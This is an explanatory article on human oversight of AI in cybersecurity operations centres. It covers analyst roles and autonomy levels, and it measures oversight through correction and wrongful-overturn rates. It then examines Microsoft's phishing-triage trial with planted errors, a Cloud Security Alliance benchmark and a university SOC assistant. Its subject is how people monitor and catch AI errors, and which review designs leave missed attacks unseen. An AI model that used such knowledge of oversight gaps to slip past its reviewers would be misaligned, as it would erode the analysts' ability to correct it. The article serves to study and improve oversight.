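# Human oversight of AI in cybersecurity: analysts as supervisors, validators and collaborators

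## What analysts do, what AI does, and what oversight has to achieve

Human oversight of AI in cybersecurity means watching, checking and correcting AI systems that help defend computers and networks. These systems now sort and investigate security alerts, recommend verdicts, cut infected machines off from the network and search software for flaws. They make mistakes at all of these jobs, and organisations rely on people to catch those mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its behaviour creates a risk. It counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a person's presence in the process is not enough on its own.

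Much of this work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them.

### One alert, from detection to closure

In a hypothetical case, an employee in the accounts department opens a spreadsheet attached to an email at two in the morning, and a script inside it contacts an unfamiliar server. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on individual computers, detects the script and raises an alert, which is a notice of a possible attack. The alert goes to the SOC's security information and event management system (SIEM), a central store of records from firewalls, servers and login services that also raises its own alerts. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the training organisation SANS that the vendor Horizon3.ai distributes, found that endpoint alerts trigger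 a response in 86% of SOCs, automated SIEM alerts in 78% and user reports in 77%.

A junior, or tier-1, analyst now does triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or shows an attack. The analyst usually follows a runbook, a written procedure for that type of alert, but the runbook is seldom enough to decide. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that analysts also weigh what a machine is for, who uses it and what the business needs to protect, and that much of this knowledge exists only in their heads. For example, an analyst who has worked somewhere for a year may know that the accounts department runs an odd-looking script from a supplier at the end of every month, even though no log records that this is routine.

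If the alert still looks suspicious, a tier-2 analyst investigates whether the script downloaded anything, whether the employee's account has logged in from somewhere new, and who else received the email. The analyst then reaches a verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious. A malicious verdict calls for containment, an action that limits the attack, such as isolating the laptop or disabling the account. Speed matters because criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first machine, and took 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026). But isolating the wrong machine stops somebody's work, which can do real damage on a hospital ward or a production line.

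Afterwards staff rebuild the laptop, restore the account, write up the case and perhaps change the detection rule. Most alerts never get that far, because a tier-1 analyst closes them as benign within minutes. That decision also matters, because a mistake produces a false negative (an attack judged benign) that probably nobody will look at again, whereas someone will complain about a false positive (harmless activity judged malicious).

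### Where AI has entered

Most current figures on alert volume come from companies that sell a remedy for it, and the figures vary widely. Kohgadai, writing for the vendor Prophet Security, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000 among 250 respondents, with 28% of alerts uninvestigated. The vendor Vectra AI puts the average at 2,992 a day and the unaddressed share at 63%, according to TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 report reveals persistent gap* (2026). *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) cites the vendor Dropzone AI's figure that 55% of alerts are never investigated. The samples probably differ in organisation size, and "unaddressed" may not mean the same as "uninvestigated". Still, even by the lowest of these figures, more than a quarter of alerts go uninvestigated, and 60% of Prophet Security's respondents said that an alert they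 had ignored later turned out to matter.

SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that reviewing 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. Without AI, many alerts would realistically not be assessed at all.

Adoption figures depend heavily on the question asked. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Prophet Security reports that 40% run AI in the SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Dropzone AI puts full production use at 39%. According to Techzine, Vectra AI found that 95% of SOC teams use AI agents or assistants "to some extent". Most SOCs now use some AI, but considerably fewer have decided how it fits into their work.

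AI can work at every stage of the laptop case. Machine learning models score the alert for severity. An AI agent, a system built on a large language model that chooses its own next step, can search the SIEM, find the other recipients of the email, look up the server and draft a verdict. Orchestration software, which runs prepared sequences of actions across many security tools, can then isolate the laptop. Among Prophet Security's AI users, 13% limit the AI to read-only triage and 44% let it recommend actions that a person carries out. 30% let it execute low-risk actions by itself, and 13% also let it execute medium-risk ones. None grants the AI full autonomy, and 57% require a person to review every verdict before closure.

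The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. Supervising AI is also becoming a job of its own. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, lists 29 functions that a SOC performs and proposes a thirtieth, supervising and configuring AI agents.

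### Three roles and two questions

The role of a person overseeing such a system depends on whether the AI's decision takes effect before they act, and on whether they judge the evidence independently or start from the AI's answer.

A **supervisor** watches a system that acts on its own and can stop it or reverse its actions. The agent isolates the laptop at 02:03, and the night analyst sees a notice and can reconnect it. By then the decision has already taken effect, and the supervisor judges only the cases brought to their attention.

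A **validator** must confirm or reject a recommendation before it takes effect. For example, the agent proposes isolation and waits for the analyst to respond. But the analyst sees the agent's answer before starting to assess the case.

A **collaborator** investigates the case with the AI and makes the final judgement. The analyst asks the agent for the other logins, disputes its interpretation of one, and writes the verdict. Albanese and colleagues compare the AI in this arrangement to an apprentice whose suggestions the analyst accepts only when evidence supports them.

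People often move between these roles without a change in job description. A collaborator who pastes the agent's summary into the case file at the end of a long shift has become a validator. A validator with forty recommendations in the queue has become a supervisor if each one goes ahead automatically after five minutes without an answer. Some SOCs also have senior analysts rework a sample of closed cases, as 40% of Prophet Security's AI users do. This is supervision after the fact, but the reviewer can still judge the case independently if they don't see the AI's verdict first.

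The more familiar terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" describe only timing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person before its decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, it acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Validators and collaborators are both in the loop, so the term gives little indication of whether anyone has examined the evidence. Supervisors are on the loop and have difficulty knowing where to look. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they need a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

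*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) offers a finer scale of five autonomy levels, modelled on those used for self-driving cars. The last column of the table below adds the three roles.

| Level | What the AI does | What the analyst does | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | Nothing | Reads logs, blocks addresses and isolates machines by hand | None |
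| 1: assisted | Scores alerts and suggests steps | Investigates and decides | Collaborator, or validator if the analyst only approves suggestions |
| 2: semi-autonomous | Prepares a response, such as isolating a critical server | Approves or rejects critical actions | Validator |
| 3: conditionally autonomous | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses, isolates machines | Reviews periodically and handles cases the AI flags as uncertain or new | Supervisor |
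| 4: fully autonomous | Hunts for threats, contains attacks, starts recovery, updates its own detection models | Audits decisions and sets policy | Supervisor, at a distance |

Mohsin and colleagues label Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop", although the supervision they describe there is on the loop. They also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. If both weights are 0.5, complexity and risk are both 0.8, and trust is 0.25, autonomy is 0.4, on the border between Levels 1 and 2. If trust rises to 0.75, autonomy for the same task rises to 0.8, which is Level 3. With complete trust, the formula gives full autonomy at any level of risk, which is hard to accept for something like shutting down a hospital's servers.

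In this model, human involvement is H = 1 − A, where A is autonomy. H measures only how much people take part, so it does not distinguish a validator who catches errors from one who approves everything.

### Why rare attacks make errors hard to see

The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks, and in a SOC it is very low. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes analysts processing tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. An invented example shows how this affects an AI system that seems very good. The system handles 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks, a base rate of 0.2%.

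| | AI verdict: malicious | AI verdict: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless activity | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the system identifies, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of its malicious verdicts that are correct, here 18 of 118, or about 15%. So about six of every seven alarms are false, even though the system mislabels only 1% of harmless activity. Precision is low because the base rate of attacks is low. If 2,000 of the 10,000 alerts were attacks, and recall and the error rate on harmless activity stayed the same, precision would be about 96%.

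None of this shows in the overall accuracy. The system classifies 9,898 alerts correctly, or 99%, but a program that marked every alert benign would score 99.8% and miss every attack.

The two kinds of error also take very different amounts of work to find. All 100 false positives are among the 118 malicious verdicts, which one analyst could review in about 20 hours at ten minutes each. The two missed attacks are among the 9,882 benign verdicts, which would take more than 1,600 hours at the same pace. An analyst who reviews only the malicious verdicts can spare colleagues a great deal of disruption but cannot find either missed attack.

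### What a person needs in order to correct the AI

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues break the task down further, partly in response to the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act. In a SOC, these amount to roughly five requirements.

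The first is evidence. The analyst must be able to open the records behind a verdict as well as the AI's summary of them, and Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, late or scattered across systems. But showing more information does not always help people judge whether the AI is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photographs and specifications agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the two agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. Pricing used cars is very different from investigating intrusions, but a screen that shows three security tools in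 agreement could easily persuade an analyst in the same way. Showing that agreement helps only if verdicts are more likely to be correct when the tools agree.

Evidence is of little use to people who lack the competence to assess it. Crowley worries about "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge", which is a plausible result when so much AI use happens outside any defined workflow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

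Validation also takes time. According to Prophet Security's survey, a thorough investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes. A validator need not repeat all of it, since that would defeat the purpose of using the AI, but someone who signs off on a verdict every twenty seconds cannot have read much of the evidence.

Analysts often lack real authority to refuse an AI's recommendation, even when they appear to have it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. Even when a reject button works, analysts may be reluctant to use it if their manager counts cases closed per shift, because each rejection lowers their count. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

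Last, the person has to make the judgement themselves. An analyst with enough evidence, training, time and authority can still copy the AI's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without seeking evidence for or against it. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition that describes using the machine's answer as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Over-reliance was a central concern of the SOC practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

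A manager can check access rights, training records and staffing levels on paper, but these don't show whether analysts are copying the AI's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such checklists with tests of whether overseers actually detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The tests cost far more, but an oversight arrangement can pass a checklist without working.

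### Two numbers that show whether oversight works

Such a test must measure two rates. The correction rate is the share of the AI's errors that the human overseer catches. The wrongful-overturn rate is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the overseer reverses. Both are needed because an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect correction rate, and one who approves everything has a wrongful-overturn rate of zero.

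Organisations can easily obtain the approval rate, but they can learn almost nothing from it about how well reviewers catch the AI's errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 invented alerts, the AI was right 9,898 times. A perfect reviewer would approve those verdicts and reject the other 102, an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer who rejected 102 verdicts at random would have the same approval rate, but would catch about one error and reverse about 101 correct decisions. A third reviewer who approved everything would have a rate of 100%, only one percentage point above the perfect reviewer's. Review that approves nearly everything, and so has a correction rate near zero, is a rubber stamp, and nobody could identify it from the approval rate alone.

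Agreement between analysts and AI has the same weakness. In Prophet Security's survey, 30% of AI users said the AI's verdicts match an experienced analyst's conclusion at least 90% of the time. This figure is informative if the analyst reached that conclusion before seeing the verdict, but otherwise some of the agreement may be copying.

The correction rate can mislead unless the SOC splits it by type of error. If the AI raises 100 false positives and misses two attacks, a reviewer who catches every false positive but neither attack has corrected 98% of the AI's errors. The correction rate for missed attacks, which is the one that matters for stopping intruders, is zero.

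Researchers often treat this kind of checking as signal detection, the statistical study of how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this approach to oversight. It separately considers how well a person can tell right verdicts from wrong ones and how ready they are to reject a verdict. An analyst who becomes more suspicious corrects more of the AI's wrong verdicts but also overturns more of its right ones. The analyst can correct more wrong verdicts without overturning more right ones only by getting better at telling them apart.

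*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharp the trade-off can be between rejecting an AI's wrong answers and accepting its right ones. It analysed over 41,000 human decisions from fields such as medical diagnosis and misinformation detection, none of them in security, and looked at cases where a person's first judgement conflicted with the AI's. People who received the AI's advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but they also kept their own wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI was right. In a simulated alternative, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. These tie-breakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, but also only 29% of its right ones. Overall accuracy was higher with tie-breakers in all ten datasets, because the AI was right 77% of the time and accepting its correct answers therefore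 mattered more. A SOC might still reasonably prefer to give analysts the AI's advice if a missed intrusion does far more harm than a false alarm.

That choice requires weighing the harm done by each kind of error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which the overseers were themselves language models. Giving them a detailed record of how the work was done cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. On 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. That may well be true in a SOC, provided the analysts have time to handle the extra alarms.

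Both rates depend on knowing which of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and a SOC usually doesn't know which attacks the AI missed. Random sampling hardly helps, since carefully re-examining 500 benign verdicts in the invented example would turn up only 0.1 missed attacks on average. The practical alternative is to plant cases with known answers among the ordinary work, such as simulated attacks that carry a false "benign" verdict, and count how many the analysts catch. Among Prophet Security's AI users, 32% already do something similar by testing verdicts against labelled data or staged attacks, but this measures the AI, not the reviewer. Planted cases have to look ordinary, since people who recognise a drill will check more carefully than usual. There also have to be enough of them to give a precise estimate. If an analyst catches 40 out of 50, the measured correction rate is 80%, but the true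 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

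## Checking AI verdicts on phishing emails: Microsoft's randomised trial

Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own Phishing Triage Agent, using planted errors of this kind. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 professional security analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, some with the agent's help and some without. Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords, money or access to a computer, but most reported emails are harmless. This was true of 82 of the 93 emails in Bono's random sample, and Microsoft puts the share above 90% in most organisations.

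### How the trial worked

Expert graders first decided which of the 93 emails were malicious. For each email in the queue, analysts could open a folder with a screenshot, the source text, a list of links, screenshots of the linked pages and cleaned copies of any attachments. They then chose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not go back.

Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the Control group worked through their emails in random order and saw no mention of AI. The 56 in the Aware group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short justification. Their emails were sorted so that those the agent had judged malicious came first. The 59 in the Blind group had their emails sorted the same way, but Bono did not tell them about the agent or show them its verdicts.

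The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so there were no mistakes for analysts to catch. Bono therefore created some by reversing the verdict on an email and attaching a justification written for a different one. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message carried the agent's justification for a real one. This produced ten attacks with a false benign verdict and five harmless emails with a false malicious verdict. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one error of each kind, plus four attacks and 19 harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly.

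That mix gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. Bono also told the Aware group that malicious verdicts were correct about 80% of the time and benign ones about 95%. Both figures were accurate for the queue, which is better information than most SOCs could give their analysts.

Pay depended on accuracy and speed. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one on a harmless email, because missed attacks do more harm than false alarms. Bono ranked the analysts on points and on speed, multiplied the two percentiles, and paid $85 to the top tenth, $70 to the next tenth, $55 to the tenth after that and $35 to everyone else who finished in good faith. These rules made copying the agent attractive, because an analyst who accepted every verdict unread would have scored 35 of the 40 available points and finished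 very quickly. Bono's reported accuracy rates imply an average of about 33 points in the Aware group and 29 in Control.

### Where the speed gain comes from

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group. This figure is an estimate for the way the product works, where the agent closes the emails it judges benign and analysts review only the ones it judges malicious. Bono calls this "resolve-benign". The Aware analysts in the experiment reviewed all 25 emails, so Bono calculated the figure by counting only their work on emails with malicious verdicts.

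The figure of 6.5 also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. The gain shrinks if the agent is less accurate or attacks are more common:

| Agent's precision and recall | Share of emails that are malicious | Attacks found per minute, relative to Control | Share of the gain from resolve-benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.8% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% | 11.8% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% |
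| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The second row is probably the best guide to normal use, since it combines the share of attacks in the random sample with the accuracy that Microsoft measures on large samples. A perfect score on 93 emails is weak evidence that an agent is perfect, because only 11 were attacks, and an agent with a true recall of 80% would catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

In the introduction, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the agent's ability to "prioritize the queue" and the other 17% to its verdicts and explanations. But the 83% comes from applying resolve-benign to the Blind group's answers, so it measures the effect of removing benign emails from the queue. Putting those emails last saves no time if analysts still work through the whole queue. Aware analysts, who had both the ordering and the verdicts, took about 50 minutes to review all 25 emails, compared with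 57 in Control. A difference that large would occur by chance nearly half the time.

Much of the gain is simple arithmetic. When 11.8% of emails are attacks, an analyst who sees only the attacks will find about 8.5 times as many per minute without working any faster or better on each one. The measured gain is smaller because Aware analysts spent longer on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes each against 1.9 in Control. (Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but they must be minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to the 50 reported for the whole queue, and nobody opens and judges 25 folders in 50 seconds.)

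Some of Microsoft's marketing omits the "per minute". Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, lists "6.5X more malicious alerts" among the agent's early results, and Microsoft (2026) claims that the agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone. It would be impossible to find 6.5 times as many attacks in the same emails, because Control analysts found 79% of them unaided. Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) does describe the result as a gain in speed, with analysts detecting malicious emails "up to 550% faster" in simulated scenarios.

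Accuracy also depends on the quality of the agent. With a perfect agent and resolve-benign, recall was 88%, against 79% in Control, and precision was 100%, against 42%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 77%. With an 80% accurate agent, precision was still 88%, but recall fell to 70%, below Control. An attack is found only if the agent flags it and an analyst then confirms it. The agent flags 80% of attacks, and the analysts confirm 88% of those.

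Bono concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs", because the fall in recall was not statistically significant. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the fall was four percentage points, with a p-value of 0.497. The margin of error was therefore roughly 11 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 7. The trial was too small to answer one of Bono's research questions, which was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as three points either side of manual work.

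### How analysts treated wrong verdicts

Bono examined how the agent's verdicts influenced analysts by comparing the Aware and Control groups across all 25 emails, including those that resolve-benign would have hidden. Control analysts never saw a verdict, so their column shows how analysts judged the same kinds of email unaided.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Aware | Control | p-value |
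|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analyst also says malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrong | Analyst also says malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Benign, correct | Analyst also says benign | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Benign, wrong | Analyst also says benign | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly called an attack benign, Aware analysts missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for Control analysts, who had no AI. But Aware analysts raised fewer false alarms, flagging 14% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly called benign, compared with 35% for Control analysts.

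Did the verdicts make analysts worse at judging emails, or only less inclined to raise the alarm? Signal detection has a standard measure for this, d′, which captures how well people separate attacks from harmless emails regardless of how readily they flag things:

d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For emails with benign verdicts, d′ is z(0.54) − z(0.14), or about 1.2, in the Aware group and z(0.83) − z(0.35), or about 1.3, in Control. These values are close, though they are rough because they come from group averages. Seeing "benign" seems to have made analysts much less willing to flag an email without much changing their ability to tell attacks from harmless mail.

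The verdict may not explain the whole gap. In the Aware group, the email with the false benign verdict always came sixth or later, after all the emails with malicious verdicts, whereas in the Control group it could appear anywhere. Aware analysts may have been more tired by then, or may have felt that the dangerous part of the queue was over. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts, so its results could help separate these explanations, but Bono's table doesn't include them.

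Bono also concludes that analysts were "not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts", because Aware analysts accepted false malicious verdicts about as often as Control analysts made the same mistake unaided, and spent 53% more time on malicious emails. This is reasonable, since people who reject 46% of the false malicious verdicts are clearly not approving everything. But in the discussion section, Bono drops the word "malicious" and claims that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp "agent verdicts". The results for benign verdicts don't support this broader claim. Aware analysts corrected 54% of the false benign verdicts, which is well above what rubber-stamping would produce but 29 points below the rate for analysts who saw no verdict.

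Even the narrower claim rests on little data. Each analyst assessed one false malicious verdict, so the comparison is between 56 judgements and 52, on only five different emails. The six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so seeing the verdict could have raised acceptance of false malicious verdicts by as much as 25 points without the trial detecting it. Because each analyst saw only one error of each kind, the results also cannot show whether everyone checked carelessly or half checked properly and the rest not at all. A SOC manager would want to know which, because they might redesign the job in the first case but only retrain some analysts in the second.

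The planted errors were probably easier to catch than real ones, because the agent had originally classified these emails correctly. An attack that the agent misclassifies may well fool people too. Correction rates could therefore be lower in daily work than in the trial, whether or not analysts see the verdict.

### A thousand reported emails

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious, and its agent's precision and recall are both 80%. The agent labels 120 emails as malicious, 96 of them correctly. It labels the other 880 as benign, but 24 of those are malicious.

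At the trial's rates, analysts would review the malicious verdicts in under six hours and confirm about 84 attacks. The SOC then has to decide what to do with the benign verdicts:

| Treatment of the 880 benign verdicts | Attacks caught, of 24 | False alarms, of 856 harmless emails | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them without review | 0 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Review them with the verdict shown | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
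| Review them with the verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

Bono argues for closing benign verdicts without review. Analysts find about 15 attacks per hour when they review malicious verdicts, but only one every two hours when they review benign verdicts with the agent's answer on screen. Bono adds that this second kind of review achieves little because analysts "are likely to agree with the agent anyway". The point about time is strong for a SOC that cannot investigate all its alerts, since those 26 hours might well prevent more harm if analysts spent them on alerts that nobody has opened.

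The point about agreement is weaker because it applies to analysts who can see the agent's verdict, and even they caught more than half of the attacks the agent missed. Control analysts, who saw no verdict, caught 83%. If people agree with the agent partly because they can see its answer, the SOC could hide the answer instead of abolishing the review.

Hiding it adds nine hours of review and 180 false alarms. If each false alarm takes a further ten minutes to clear up, the total rises from about 46 hours to 85, or between five and six extra hours for each of the seven additional attacks caught. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed phishing email can do. The employee who reported it was already suspicious, so much of the danger lies with colleagues who received the same message and did not report it. The employee may also trust the email after hearing that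 it is harmless. A stolen password can easily create more than six hours of work for an organisation, but most phishing emails probably never lead to one.

With resolve-benign, the SOC finds about 84 of the 120 attacks in under six hours. With fully manual review, it finds about 95 in 39 hours. If analysts review the emails the AI judged malicious and then go through the rest with the verdicts hidden, they find about 104 in 41 hours. The difference between 95 and 104 is too small for a trial of this size to establish, but resolve-benign clearly takes far less time than the other two.

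The estimate for hidden verdicts is probably optimistic. One in five of the emails that Control analysts saw was an attack, whereas the rate among emails the AI judged benign would be one in 37. Bono assumes that the higher share in the trial did not greatly change what Control analysts expected, but people who rarely find an attack may start to look less carefully.

A SOC could also review only some of the benign verdicts, either those the agent is least sure of or a random sample. Random sampling works much better here than in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, because one benign verdict in 37 is wrong. A random quarter of the benign verdicts, 220 emails, would contain six attacks on average. Analysts could review these emails in about nine hours with the verdicts hidden and would catch about five of the six attacks. The SOC would also get a regular estimate of how many attacks its agent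 misses.

### Automatic closure in the product

Microsoft now calls the product the Security Alert Triage Agent. It still closes alerts it classifies as benign and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. Analysts therefore validate the agent's decisions to flag alerts as malicious, but at most supervise its decisions to close benign ones.

Microsoft lets supervisors correct a benign verdict. They can filter for cases that the agent has handled, read its reasoning and evidence, and change the classification. For email alerts, they can also write a correction in plain language, which the agent applies to similar emails once someone with the right permissions has approved it. But an analyst must first choose to look at a case that is already closed. Microsoft's listed performance measures are daily activity, average time to triage and computing capacity used, none of which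 would reveal a missed attack. Microsoft (2026) also reports that the agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month, but this figure doesn't show whether the agent missed attacks, because closing them by mistake would save just as much time.

Microsoft is also extending the agent beyond email. A preview version triages some cloud alerts and three kinds of identity alert, one of which warns that an intruder has taken over an account after trying common passwords on many. Bono's trial did not test the agent on any of these alerts. Mistakes on them can do more harm, because wrongly closing an alert about a stolen account leaves an intruder inside, whereas a phishing email is only an attempt. Analysts cannot yet teach the agent from its mistakes on the new alert types, because that feature works only for email and collaboration alerts.

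### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

A second randomised study, from the same year, covered longer investigations. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate two alerts with or without an AI agent from Dropzone AI. One alert concerned access to a cloud storage folder and the other a series of failed logins. The manual group used two standard tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

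In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), the group with AI was more accurate and faster on both alerts. An answer counted as accurate if the participant correctly identified whether the case needed further action. On the storage alert, 97% of the AI group did so, against 68% of the manual group. On the login alert, 85% did, against 63%. The AI group took 58 minutes on the storage alert and 30 on the login alert, while the manual group took 105 and 78.

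Dropzone AI paid for at least part of the Cloud Security Alliance's benchmark study. The company's post *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* describes the study as "commissioned by Dropzone AI", although its *CSA Benchmark Study* post calls it independent. The Cloud Security Alliance describes Dropzone as a corporate member that supports the project without influencing its content. Microsoft was also testing its own product, so both studies involve a commercial interest. But in the Microsoft trial, Bono planted errors and published the unflattering results along with the rest.

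The Cloud Security Alliance's accounts of its study mention no planted errors and no case in which the AI's advice was wrong, so the study gives no correction rate. If the agent was right about the storage alert, for example, participants who copied its conclusion would have scored the same as those who checked every log. The results are good evidence that sound advice helps analysts, which matters to anyone deciding whether to buy such a tool, but they can't show whether analysts would notice bad advice.

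Both groups rated their confidence between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4, even though the manual group got about a third of its answers wrong. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to accuracy in this study even without AI, so the ratings don't support Virtualization Review's conclusion that they are a sign of real efficiency "rather than overreliance on automation".

The claims about fatigue also need caution. The Cloud Security Alliance checked each investigation against seven steps that experts considered necessary. Between the first alert and the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the AI group. Fatigue could explain the larger drop in the manual group, but the two alerts were different, and the second may have been harder to document fully without the tool. Two investigations are also a limited test of fatigue because they take much less time than a normal shift.

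Both alerts had already passed initial triage, and the study concerned cases that, in the report's words, need people "to validate a malicious finding". Dropzone says its product also automates tier-1 triage, removing false positives before an analyst sees them, but the study did not test that stage.

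## Investigating alongside an AI assistant: a university security team

In Microsoft's trial, analysts in the Aware group saw the agent's verdict on every email whether they wanted it or not, but analysts who can choose what to ask an AI seldom ask for a verdict. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to the language model GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned commands, typically asking what a particular command does. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code and scripts. Only about 4% asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. Of the roughly 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a judgement, and all of those came from seven analysts.

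Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and context and prefer to make the decision themselves. They recommend that investigation tools show log excerpts and command traces and leave out the label. Microsoft's trial gives some support to hiding the label, but the analysts' queries to GPT-4 are limited evidence of what they prefer. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data, so it could rarely have known enough to give a useful verdict. Use was also very uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 of the queries. GPT-4's explanations of commands could also steer a decision without stating a verdict, because they often pointed out suspicious behaviour. The study did not measure whether the answers were right. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked on the study with eSentire, plans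 a follow-up using two years of data and analysts' own accounts.

Newer assistants can search the logs themselves, and they draft a verdict on every case. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how people worked with one. Two doctoral researchers spent about 14 months as tier-1 analysts in the SOC of a large university, where most of the analysts are students working 10 to 20 hours a week. They built an assistant around the work they were doing, used it themselves, and opened it to colleagues for the last four months. Managers chose experienced analysts to try it because they thought these analysts would be less likely to miss its mistakes. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets (case files for alerts), and three of the six handled 100 of those tickets. Use was voluntary, so analysts may have picked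 tickets they expected the assistant to handle well.

### How the assistant investigates a ticket

The analyst enters a ticket number, and a language model then alternates between working out what information it lacks and calling a tool to get it. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe an earlier version and trace one case from start to finish. A device on the university's network had contacted an outside address, and the traffic matched the signature of a known backdoor (a signature is a pattern that triggers an alert). The assistant took six steps:

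1. It searched the network logs for traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the outside domain and address on VirusTotal, a service that collects results from many antivirus engines. Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the internal address of the device.
4. It searched the records of which device had held that internal address at the time.
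5. It looked up the device's owner in the university's directory.
6. It wrote a report concluding that the device was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

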